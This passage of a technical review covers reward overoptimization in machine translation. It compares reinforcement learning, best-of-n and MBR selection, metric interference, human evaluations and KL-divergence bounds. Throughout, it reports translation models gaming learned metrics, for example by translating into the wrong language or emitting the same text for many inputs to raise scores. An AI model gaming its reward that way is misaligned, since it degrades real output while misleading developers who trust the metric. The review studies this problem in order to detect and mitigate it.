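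Liu and colleagues found that blocking one exploit can leave another. For xCOMET, a relative of COMET, they first gave any translation in the wrong language the lowest possible reward. They then added a reward for matching words in the source to words in the translation, which should discourage omissions and additions. The table shows the effect of each step on translations out of the seven main languages.

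| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| QE only | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| QE and language check | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| QE, language check and word matching | 18.1 | 70.3 |

With the language check alone, xCOMET rose but spBLEU fell below its starting point. The researchers attribute the drop to translations that added content, but their length figures don't fully support this. The translations averaged 79 tokens (words or pieces of words), well above the references' 62, but the starting model's translations were even longer, at 83. Adding word matching reduced the average to 65 tokens and raised spBLEU above its starting point.

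The best weight for word matching depended on which metric the researchers trusted. Raising the weight from 0 to 20 lifted spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7 on a validation set, but lowered xCOMET from 73.6 to 72.5 and worsened the MetricX score. Liu and colleagues followed spBLEU because they feared that training had inflated the learned metrics' scores. This choice is reasonable, but it makes the final system depend on word overlap, the kind of measure that learned metrics were supposed to replace.

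Human annotators preferred the repaired system to the starting model overall. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the repaired system's translation in 42% of cases and the starting model's in 24%, and called 34% ties. For English–Kannada, they preferred the repaired system's in 51% of cases and the starting model's in 10%. The annotators didn't compare different weights, so their judgments don't show whether spBLEU or xCOMET was the better guide.

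### Combining several rewards

A developer can also combine metrics with different weaknesses, so that a bad translation has to score well on all of them to earn a high reward. When Yan and colleagues optimized BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET for English–German, the hotel reviews disappeared and every test sentence appears to have received a different translation. Combining BLEURT and COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. Mixing in the ordinary training loss also prevented the collapse.

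Li and colleagues tried a different remedy with their subtitle system. They repeatedly retrained the reward model on Qwen's latest translations and then resumed training Qwen. This helped at first, but between the last two rounds the average score GPT-4o gave the translations fell from 3.68 to 3.53 out of 4 while their CometKiwi score rose slightly, so updating the reward model had not eliminated the divergence.

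In a separate experiment on WMT data, they also trained the reward model to predict each translation's BLEU score. Without this addition, English–Chinese BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1 over three rounds while CometKiwi rose from 69.6 to 71.9. With it, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 and CometKiwi from 69.1 to 72.6. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) describes a simpler mixture, BLEU plus CometKiwi, which a translation earns only if the response follows the required format.

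Google's TranslateGemma, a family of translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, was trained with a more elaborate combination of reward models. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), its developers fine-tuned Gemma 3, a general language model, on translation data and then applied reinforcement learning. One reward model, MetricX, scores the whole translation. Another, AutoMQM, marks individual errors as a human MQM rater would, so training can penalize the specific words that are wrong. Another judges whether the translation sounds natural.

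The mixture also includes a general-purpose reward model from Gemma's own training, which covers reasoning and instruction following. TranslateGemma's developers thus used both translation metrics and a chatbot's reward model as rewards in a single training run.

Liu and colleagues' tests indicate that this training didn't make the model collapse. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 16.0 spBLEU over 1,414 translation directions, close to the 17.3 of LLaMAX3, which has twice as many parameters. More reinforcement learning with their repaired reward raised the average to 17.0. They didn't test the model from before its original reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much that stage helped.

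## Do human raters confirm the gains, and can a second metric stand in for them?

Human raters confirmed the gains from learned metrics in one major study but not in a later one. In 2021, professional translators preferred translations that researchers had selected with a learned metric. In 2024, raters in a study of more languages saw no general improvement, although scores on several learned metrics rose substantially. A second metric is a poor substitute for raters because it often shares the first metric's errors. RLHF experiments that use one reward model to check another have the same problem.

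In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from leading computational linguistics conferences in 2025 and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

### Raters preferred the selected translations in 2021

In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) translated between English and German, using MBR decoding to choose among 1,000 samples per sentence. Professional translators then marked the errors using MQM. The table shows the English–German results. The YiSi metric compares word vectors and isn't trained on human ratings.

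| Translation | BLEURT | BLEU | MQM error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 71.6 | 34.3 | 2.03 |
| Selected with BLEU | 70.5 | 34.7 | 1.86 |
| Selected with YiSi | 71.6 | 34.2 | 2.45 |
| Selected with BLEURT | 79.0 | 25.4 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 75.6 | 31.5 | 0.39 |

Selecting translations with BLEURT reduced the error score by 18% compared with beam search, and an older version of BLEURT did slightly better, with an error score of 1.57. For German-to-English translation, the reduction from 0.35 to 0.27 was not statistically significant.

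The gain was real, but smaller than the BLEURT scores suggested. BLEURT scored the selected translations above the human translation, while the translators gave them an error score more than four times that of the human translation. BLEU fell by nine points despite the gain, so a researcher who used it to check BLEURT would have rejected a real improvement.

The result also depended on the translation model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a model a quarter of the size, selecting with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered the translators' average rating from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. They concluded that MBR decoding needs good candidates to beat beam search.

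### Raters saw no general improvement in 2024

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general language model, produce 128 translations of each source text. They then used each of 17 metrics to select one of the translations, with MBR decoding for the reference-based metrics and best-of-n for the QE metrics. They compared the selected translations with those from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step. The table shows the results of selecting with MetricX, averaged over 14 language pairs.

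| Metric | Greedy decoding | Selected with MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.56 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 |

MetricX's predicted error fell by 58%. Scores from XCOMET, CometKiwi and the QE version of MetricX also clearly improved. COMET-22 and BLEURT scores fell slightly, and BLEU fell a lot, but BLEU had fallen just as much in 2021, when the translations really were better.

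The researchers then collected MQM ratings for 400 source segments in each of six language pairs: Chinese to English, and English to German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili. One rater judged all the competing translations of each segment, so a harsh rater could not put one method at a disadvantage. Selecting translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and in some cases was significantly worse, as with MetricX for Chinese–English and MetricX-QE for English–Malayalam. Selecting with a combination of metrics did beat greedy decoding, so the samples contained better translations than the greedy ones.

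In one example, a rater caught an error that MetricX and XCOMET both missed. In the Chinese text, a customer calls to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding translated this correctly, but both metrics selected a translation in which the seller says they "don't have it in stock yet". The rater gave this translation 10 penalty points for accuracy, equal to two major errors. MetricX predicted less error for it (0.26) than for the greedy translation (0.66), and XCOMET gave it a perfect score.

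Kovacs and colleagues point out that MBR decoding with MetricX compares the candidate translations with one another without using the source. If many candidates contain the same fluent mistake, it looks correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because selecting with QE metrics, which do use the source, did no better.

### What changed between the two studies?

The translation systems had improved. In 2021, beam search had an error score of 2.03, compared with 0.39 for a human translator, so there was plenty of room for improvement. In 2024, the raters preferred greedy decoding to the human reference in all six language pairs, so either Gemini was very good or the references were poor. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that metrics used to help mainly by selecting more fluent translations, and that modern systems are already fluent. In their results, selecting with one metric generally improved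 fluency in high-resource languages but reduced accuracy in most language pairs.

The 2021 error counts only partly support this explanation. Selecting with BLEURT reduced major errors in awkward style from 66 to 46 and in terminology or inappropriate wording from 151 to 98. But it also reduced major mistranslations from 70 to 58 and major omissions from 18 to 7, so the earlier gains included accuracy.

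The choice of metric might also matter, and the 2024 raters never saw translations selected with BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues compared other metrics' scores with their existing MQM ratings to estimate how those metrics would have done, and found no single metric likely to have done much better. This is weak evidence, because most of the rated translations had already been selected using some metric.

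They also suspected that the metrics did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, but found no clear pattern. For English–German, selecting with MetricX raised the error score on news from 1.95 to 3.47 and lowered it on social media posts from 1.29 to 1.17, although neither difference was significant.

The successful study chose from 1,000 samples and the unsuccessful one from 128, so stronger selection doesn't explain the failure. The two studies also used different languages and sampling methods, and no experiment has changed these factors one at a time. The most plausible explanation is that selection helps most when a system produces good candidates but doesn't reliably rank them first. The small model from 2021 produced too few good candidates, and by 2024 greedy decoding may have been good enough that selection could add little.

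### Why a second metric agrees with the first

Because most learned metrics share training data and design, they tend to make the same mistakes. In an early example from the 2021 study, Freitag and colleagues also used best-of-1,000 with two QE versions of COMET, from 2020 and 2021. Each version scored the other's selections above beam search output. The translators rated both sets of selections below beam search output, at 4.05 and 3.44 against 4.47, and some selections had nothing to do with the source.

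Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. It occurs when developers evaluate a system with the same metric they used to improve it, or a related one. To see how it affects the scores of individual translations, they compared two ways of improving on Tower-v2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter translation model. They either replaced it with the 70-billion-parameter version, which involved no selection by a metric, or kept the small model and used COMET to select among 20 candidates by MBR decoding.

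With the larger model, COMET and the character-overlap score chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of English–Chinese translations. With selection by COMET, the figure was about 63%, and for roughly a third of the translations COMET rose while chrF fell. COMET also tended to rise when chrF didn't change. A fall in chrF doesn't necessarily mean a translation got worse, so the researchers repeated the comparison with human scores from WMT's 2024 competition. Here too, selecting with COMET had inflated COMET scores relative to the human scores.

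Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than selecting with COMET did. This inflation was not visible in the average COMET score, which fell slightly, from 87.2 to 87.1, but would presumably have fallen further without it. A researcher who used COMET to check a system optimized with BLEURT would therefore have underestimated the decline.

The problem extends beyond COMET-type metrics to language models trained to judge text. Pombal and colleagues also selected Chinese–English translations with two such models, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. Selecting with either one raised both models' scores and lowered COMET and chrF.

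Interference was weaker when the metric only selected training data. The researchers used each of three QE metrics to choose 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, then trained a small language model on each selection. Each metric scored the model trained on its own selection highest. But by nearly all the metrics, including BLEU, the filtered data was better than a random sample. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning, which optimizes a metric much more directly than filtering does and can make a translation system collapse.

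### Correcting an inflated score

To undo the distortion, Pombal and colleagues developed MintAdjust, which estimates what a metric's score would have been without the optimization. It requires no human ratings. Suppose a system uses COMET to select its translations:

1. Collect translations from systems that didn't use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores.
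3. Score the optimized system's translations with the other metrics, and use the regression model to predict their COMET scores.
4. Use these predictions in place of the actual COMET scores.

For example, if ordinary translations with a certain set of scores on the other metrics average 85 on COMET, MintAdjust gives about 85 to an optimized translation with the same scores, even if COMET gives it 88. The correction can't be complete, because the optimization has also inflated some of the other scores.

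The researchers tested MintAdjust on a version of Tower-v2 entered in WMT's 2024 competition. This version used COMET for MBR decoding, and automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. The table uses soft pairwise accuracy to show how well different scores reproduced the human comparisons between Tower-v2 and its competitors. A metric scores well on this measure if it puts two systems in the same order as the raters, with about the same confidence.

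| Score | All competitors | Strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

XCOMET and MetricX did slightly worse than COMET, the metric the system had optimized. MintAdjust was slightly better than COMET against the strongest competitors but no better overall. Another version, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the competing systems, reached 0.866 overall. It was the best of many combinations the researchers tried on the same test data, so it may do worse on new data.

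### WMT's automatic and human rankings

WMT's organizers expected the same problem in 2025. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published automatic rankings before the human evaluation was ready, and warned that these might favor systems that used MBR decoding or QE to select their translations. For most language pairs, the ranking gave equal weight to five scores, three from trained metrics and two from language models prompted to rate each translation.

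Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in every language pair except one. But in the final results, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), human raters placed it considerably below the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, ahead of the other models in 14 language pairs.

The component scores in the preliminary ranking show where the advantage came from.

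| Score | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Czech: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Egyptian Arabic: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 5.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| XCOMET | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 | 83.8 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| Automatic rank | 1st | 2nd | 1st | 8th |

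All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini in both translation directions from English, while both language models scored Gemini higher. The trained metrics are similar models trained on similar data, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence for Shy-hunyuan-MT than to three independent ones. For English–Bhojpuri, the organizers instead used only chrF++, a relative of chrF. Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st there, although it may simply have been worse at a low-resource language.

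Shy-hunyuan-MT was still good for its size. Among constrained systems, which had to be open and have at most 20 billion parameters, it was in the top group in 10 language pairs. The raters' results contradict only its lead over much larger models.

The automatic ranking also affected which systems the raters judged. The organizers couldn't have raters judge every system, so they typically chose 18 for each language pair, starting with the eight constrained systems that had the best automatic scores and then adding the best-scoring of the rest. For systems that weren't chosen, the automatic rank became the official result. Raters might therefore never have seen a good system that the metrics underrated.

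### Can language models replace the raters?

The two language models did better than the trained metrics in this comparison, and later tests suggest that this wasn't luck. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took eight random translations of each of about 200 English paragraphs from the 2025 competition, for both Chinese and Russian. They measured agreement with the human ratings by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The best trained metric, a version of CometKiwi, scored 5.2% for Chinese and 8.6% for Russian, while the best language models, which compared the translations in pairs, scored 23.1% and 30.8%.

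Translation developers have started to act on such results. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on Cohere's translation model, states that XCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well with human evaluation, so it relies on the language model GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge. *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares its developers' own automatic scorer with ten human annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the scorer ranked fourth of the 11.

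These tests don't show that a language model would remain accurate if developers optimized for its scores. METEOR's ranking version also agreed well with raters until researchers tuned systems to it. In 2025, some competitors had already used the organizers' method, which prompts a language model for scores, as a training reward. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select the translations they submitted in 2026, including some it had written. A different language model might share Gemini's preferences, as the two judges in Pombal and colleagues' experiment shared each other's. WMT (2026) still evaluates systems with human raters.

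### How far can the raters be trusted?

Human ratings are a better gold standard than a related metric, but their reliability depends on the raters. Crowd workers' ratings had proved unreliable on WMT's 2020 data, so the 2021 study of MBR decoding used professional translators even for its cheaper ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

Expertise matters especially when researchers are looking for overoptimization, because an optimized translation can be fluent and wrong. A rater couldn't tell from the English alone that the seller hadn't mentioned stock, and would need the Chinese source and preferably the sentence before it. A crowd worker who judges mainly by fluency could make the same mistake as MetricX, and the human score would then rise along with the metric.

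Professional ratings are noisy too. Kovacs and colleagues had only one rater per translation, so they couldn't check how consistent the ratings were. Their study is large enough to cast serious doubt on the gains measured by the metrics, but it could easily have missed a small true improvement or decline in one language pair.

Reference translations aren't a reliable gold standard either. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, the human reference was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. A metric that rewards similarity to a reference may therefore penalize a system for producing a better translation than the reference.

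### When the gold standard is another reward model

The same reasoning applies to RLHF experiments that use a reward model as the gold standard. Write the proxy score as P = Q + S + E, where Q is true quality, S is an error that the proxy shares with the gold model, and E is the proxy's own error. The gold score is G = Q + S + F, where F is the gold model's own error. If all these quantities are independent and normally distributed, an output whose proxy score is t above average has the following expected gains:

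$$\text{gold gain}=t\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)},\qquad \text{true gain}=t\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)}$$

If Q, S and E vary equally, a proxy gain of 3 points comes with a gold gain of 2 and a true gain of 1. A researcher comparing the proxy and gold gains would conclude that two-thirds of the improvement was real, when only a third was. Averaging over more outputs doesn't help, because the shared error doesn't cancel.

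In this simple case, quality still rises. But if the shared error is occasionally very large, quality can fall while both scores keep rising. The plot of gold score against KL divergence will then have no peak, although a plot of human ratings would.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model labeled the proxies' training data, so the proxies learned its errors. This is one more reason to expect human ratings to peak earlier than the gold score did.

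Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge in their study of DPO. GPT-4 hadn't produced the preference data, so it is more like the language models that disagreed with the trained metrics at WMT, and is probably a better check. It could still share some of the labelers' preferences, such as one for longer summaries.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that systems trained with RLHF or DPO might suffer less from this problem, since these methods don't use the evaluation metric directly. They also note that the preference data resembles the data used to build the metrics, which could lead to the same bias. They didn't test either possibility.

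A fall in the gold score is therefore more informative than a rise when the gold model is closely related to the proxy. The fall probably reflects a real decline in quality, because errors shared by the two models would tend to hide one. Human raters may find no improvement when the score rises, as XCOMET's did for the translations selected with MetricX.

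## How hard do translation methods optimize, compared with RLHF?

Selecting translations is mild optimization compared with reinforcement learning, as measured by KL divergence from the base policy. Freitag and colleagues (2021) selected from 1,000 candidates, and Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, from up to 1,024. By the best-of-n formula, this is a divergence of about 6 nats. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

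But equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization. A translation system's KL can grow by several nats just from changes in wording, while about 2 nats can be enough for the system to start translating nearly everything into the wrong language.

### Where the best-of-n formula comes from

Rank all the possible outputs for a prompt by score, and let u be the share of the base policy's samples that score below a given output. If that output is one of the n samples, best-of-n selects it only when the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n samples could be the winner, so the output becomes nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. With n = 8, outputs at the very top of the ranking become eight times as likely, and those in the middle become a sixteenth as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs:

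$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | KL (nats) | Who selected from this many |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | He and colleagues, in each round of training |
| 128 | 3.86 | Kovacs and colleagues |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | Tan and colleagues |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | Gao and colleagues |

Each doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats.

### A limit that covers MBR decoding

The formula doesn't apply exactly to MBR decoding, because a candidate's score there depends on which other samples the system happened to draw. A slightly looser limit covers both methods. If a method draws n candidates from the base policy and outputs one of them, it can output y only when y is among the candidates. The chance of that is at most n times the chance that a single sample is y. No output can therefore become more than n times as likely as before, and

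$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\le\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log n=\log n$$

The log n limit is 4.9 nats for 128 candidates and 6.9 for 1,000, however the method chooses among them. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives limits for best-of-n on a family of divergences. The strictest of these depends only on the largest factor by which any output became more likely, and its limit is also log n.

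The base policy here is the distribution that the candidates are sampled from. Translation researchers often exclude improbable words before sampling, which already changes the system's behavior, and the limit doesn't include that change.

The limit also fails if later candidates depend on earlier ones. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models translate a text and then repeatedly asked them for a better version. The revisions don't come from the base policy, so selecting among 30 of them can move the system by more than log 30, or 3.4 nats.

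### When the samples repeat

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the best-of-n formula gives only an upper limit. The formula is accurate when the system is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n samples, but can be far too high otherwise.

Suppose a system has only two translations of a sentence, and it produces the one with the higher metric score 10% of the time. Best-of-8 outputs that translation whenever it appears among the eight samples, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57. The divergence is

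$$0.57\log\frac{0.57}{0.1}+0.43\log\frac{0.43}{0.9}\approx 0.67\text{ nats}$$

The formula gives 1.20 nats, and its error grows with more samples. The true divergence can't exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats, which it reaches when the system always outputs the better-scored translation. But the formula gives 3.86 nats for n = 128 and keeps rising with n.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. If no output has a probability above 1 in 10,000, the error for best-of-8 is at most about 0.011 nats. For best-of-1,024, the bound is about 210 nats, which is too loose to be useful.

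One proposed estimate of the divergence uses the probability that the base policy gives to each selected output, which a translation system can calculate. In the two-translation example, this estimate averages 0.72 nats. The conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence is unproven, but it held in tens of thousands of random trials.

### Does best-of-n push translation systems less?

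A short sentence has few good translations, while a chatbot can answer most questions in many ways. Samples from a translation system should therefore repeat more often, so best-of-n should shift its output distribution less than a chatbot's for the same n.

Wu and colleagues measured how often independent samples from Qwen3-32B, a general language model, exactly repeated an earlier translation. They report a duplicate rate of about 0.9 for the second sample, but their figure plots the share of samples that are new, so the true duplicate rate is probably about 0.1. Repeats are probably common for short texts, where the formula would be badly wrong, and rare for paragraphs, where it would be nearly right.

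Near-repeats matter as well as exact ones, because KL counts two translations that differ by a comma as different outputs. Suppose we replace each of the two translations in the example above with a thousand rewordings of it. Exact repeats are now rare, so the KL for best-of-8 is close to 1.20 nats. But if every rewording of the better-scored translation outscores every rewording of the other, the system's choice between the two meanings has still moved by only 0.67 nats, which is the change a rater who cares about meaning would see.

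An experiment in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) hints that translation samples are unusually alike. It used MBR decoding with 64 candidates and increased the number of stand-in references from 4 to 64. The COMET score for English–German translation barely changed, from 85.7 to 85.9, while the BERTScore for a set of image captions rose from 42.9 to 48.6. The first few translations may resemble the rest, in which case additional ones add little information. But the two tasks used different models and metrics, so this is weak evidence.

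Best-of-n therefore probably puts less optimization pressure on a translation system than on a chatbot at the same n, though none of these studies tested this directly.

### Why training can go further than selection

A developer can train the system on the selected translations, then select again from the improved system's outputs. If training reproduced the distribution of selected translations exactly, two rounds of best-of-8 would equal best-of-64, and t rounds would equal best-of-8ᵗ. Six rounds would reach a KL divergence of 11.5 nats from the original system, more than best-of-60,000, with only eight translations per sentence in each round.

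He et al. ran 10 rounds with LLaMA-2 and 20 with NLLB, which would be about 20 and 41 nats by this calculation. The models could have moved by a quite different amount, since fine-tuning copies the selected outputs imperfectly and repeated outputs lower the true figure. But a training method can clearly optimize hard even with a small n.

Each step of reinforcement learning also starts from the policy the last step produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence from the base policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. PPO slows this growth by limiting how far the policy moves from its recent versions, but it doesn't keep the policy near the base policy.

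Training can also make an output common even if selection would almost never find it. The system that Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT produced the same hotel review for 23% of its test sentences. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, so best-of-1,024 could reach that rate only if the base policy already produced this exact review, including its garbled word, at least once in about every 4,500 translations.

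Going further is less harmful if the developer replaces the reward model along the way. Using their fitted curve for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if a developer divided a run of total distance d into k equal parts and trained a new reward model for each. The final gold score would be higher by

$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

In the earlier example (α = 1 and β = 0.4), the gold score peaks at 1.8, at a distance of 20 nats. Using four reward models in succession would raise the score at that distance to 4.3. This estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances simply add up, and the researchers didn't test it. Li and colleagues retrained their reward model between rounds, but GPT-4o's ratings of their subtitle translations still fell in the last round.

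### Why equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't use KL to compare the two methods.

A policy can use up KL on changes that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. Suppose a translation system makes ten independent choices between equally good wordings, each with even odds, and training happens to make all ten deterministic. The divergence is 10 log 2, or 6.9 nats, which is more than the best-of-n formula gives for n = 1,024, even though the translations are no better or worse.

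The other is that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior drastically. Liu and colleagues' training against MetricX raised the share of translations in the wrong language from 7.7% to 92.4%. The smallest average divergence that allows this is

$$0.924\log\frac{0.924}{0.077}+0.076\log\frac{0.076}{0.923}\approx 2.1\text{ nats}$$

If every prompt started with the same error rate, a policy could do the same damage with a KL divergence of 2.1 nats from the initial model, about as much as best-of-21 sampling. The trained model may have moved much further than that.

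Output length also complicates comparisons between the fields, because the divergence of a whole output is the sum of the divergences at each word. A total divergence of ten nats averages 0.5 nats per word in a 20-word sentence, but only 0.02 in a 500-word chatbot answer.

OpenAI describes best-of-n as more efficient per nat when the KL budget is small, and reinforcement learning as needing less computing power when the budget is large. In its WebGPT project, which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 beat the reinforcement-learning model. By the formula, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of only 3.2 nats. OpenAI notes that best-of-64 also visited many more websites, which may have helped.

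Another way to compare how hard two methods optimize is by how much each raises the proxy score, at least when both optimize the same metric. By this measure, reinforcement learning is not always the stronger optimizer. In Ramos and colleagues' experiment, best-of-100 raised the QE score far more than PPO did.

Tan and colleagues compared selection and training for English–Chinese translation. For selection, they used CometKiwi to choose among samples from Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model. For training, they reproduced the method from *MT-R1-Zero*, using GRPO with a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward.

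| Method | BLEU | ReMedy | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 35.2 | 64.6 | 3.10 | 73.6 |
| Best of 8 | 35.8 | 66.6 | 2.52 | 77.0 |
| Best of 1,024 | 35.4 | 67.0 | 2.31 | 79.1 |
| GRPO training | 27.8 | 66.4 | 2.43 | 78.0 |

The trained model and best-of-8 scored about the same on the three learned metrics, but training lowered BLEU by more than seven points, while best-of-8 raised it slightly. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning moves a policy further from its starting point for the same gain. The drop in BLEU doesn't show that the trained model's translations were worse, because raters didn't judge them and BLEU can fall when translations improve. With the 3-billion-parameter model, however, training lowered every score in the comparison, including the learned metrics.

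### What happens as n rises

The same researchers tested n at every power of two up to 1,024, with models from 3 to 72 billion parameters. For six high-resource language pairs, scores on the learned metrics were still rising at 1,024. BLEU and chrF++ rose until n was about 16 to 32, then fell slightly.

That small fall resembles the RLHF curve, but human ratings suggest that the translations had improved overall. Four bilingual annotators marked errors in English–Japanese translations of 50 segments for each model size and gave each translation an overall score.

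| Model size | One sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The human references scored 73.5. The 3-billion-parameter model with selection beat the 14-billion model without it but lost to the 32-billion one, so Tan and colleagues' conclusion that small models with n = 1,024 consistently beat larger models with n = 1 does not hold for every larger model.

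These gains seem to conflict with Kovacs and colleagues' finding that selecting from 128 candidates with one metric brought no general improvement. Different baselines probably explain part of the discrepancy. Kovacs and colleagues compared the selected translations with greedy decoding, while Tan and colleagues compared them with a single random sample. Random sampling sometimes spoils a translation by picking an improbable word, so some of the gain may come from avoiding those errors. The gains were also much larger for the weaker models, which had more room to improve.

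For English–Icelandic, the one low-resource pair, chrF++ fell substantially as n rose for every model except the largest, while the learned metrics kept rising. The selected translations contained more and more Chinese. For a sentence about the oversight of jails, the best of 64 candidates was an attempt at Icelandic and scored 0.36 on CometKiwi. The best of 256 had a long stretch of Chinese and scored 0.41. The best of 1,024 was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80.

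Selection can find such a candidate only if the system produces it, which is more likely with more samples. A developer who tests a metric at a small n could therefore miss an exploit that dominates at a large n, even though KL rises slowly and smoothly as n grows.

### More references are not more optimization

In MBR decoding, a developer can add stand-in references without adding candidates. This leaves the log n limit unchanged and usually makes the metric's scores more accurate.

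*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai et al., 2026) tested this on English–German with 256 candidates per sentence. The table shows the results when chrF or BLEURT selected the translation.

| Selected with | References | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 4 | 50.4 | 53.3 | 73.6 | 21.2 |
| chrF | 32 | 52.2 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 23.0 |
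| chrF | 256 | 52.5 | 54.7 | 75.7 | 23.3 |
| BLEURT | 4 | 49.1 | 59.2 | 76.3 | 20.5 |
| BLEURT | 32 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 77.1 | 21.6 |
| BLEURT | 256 | 50.4 | 61.1 | 77.2 | 21.8 |

All the scores rose together, so the extra references didn't improve the selecting metric's score at the expense of the others. Selecting with BLEURT still gave a lower BLEU score than ordinary sampled output, which scored 23.2, but more references narrowed the gap. The researchers also argue that a larger set of candidates makes overfitting worse, but the table can't be used to test this because the number of candidates never changed.

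Kamigaito and colleagues explain why the extra references help. Suppose raters would give a candidate 80 points, and the metric gives it 70 against one stand-in reference and 94 against another. The average is 82, so its squared error is only 4, although the squared errors of the two scores average 148. The difference, 144, is the spread of the two scores around their own average:

$$\text{error of the average}=\text{average error}-\text{spread}$$

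Every term here is squared. If both references had given 70, there would be no spread and the squared error would be 100. A second reference therefore helps only if it leads to a different score. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that adding samples doesn't guarantee better selection, because the new ones may be redundant. Averaging also can't remove an error that the metric makes with every reference, such as overlooking a wrong number.

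### Did human ratings ever peak?

None of these experiments could have detected a peak in human ratings as n rises. Tan and colleagues collected ratings only for n = 1, which is a random sample, and n = 1,024. Quality might have peaked at n = 64 and then declined, but still been higher at n = 1,024 than at n = 1.

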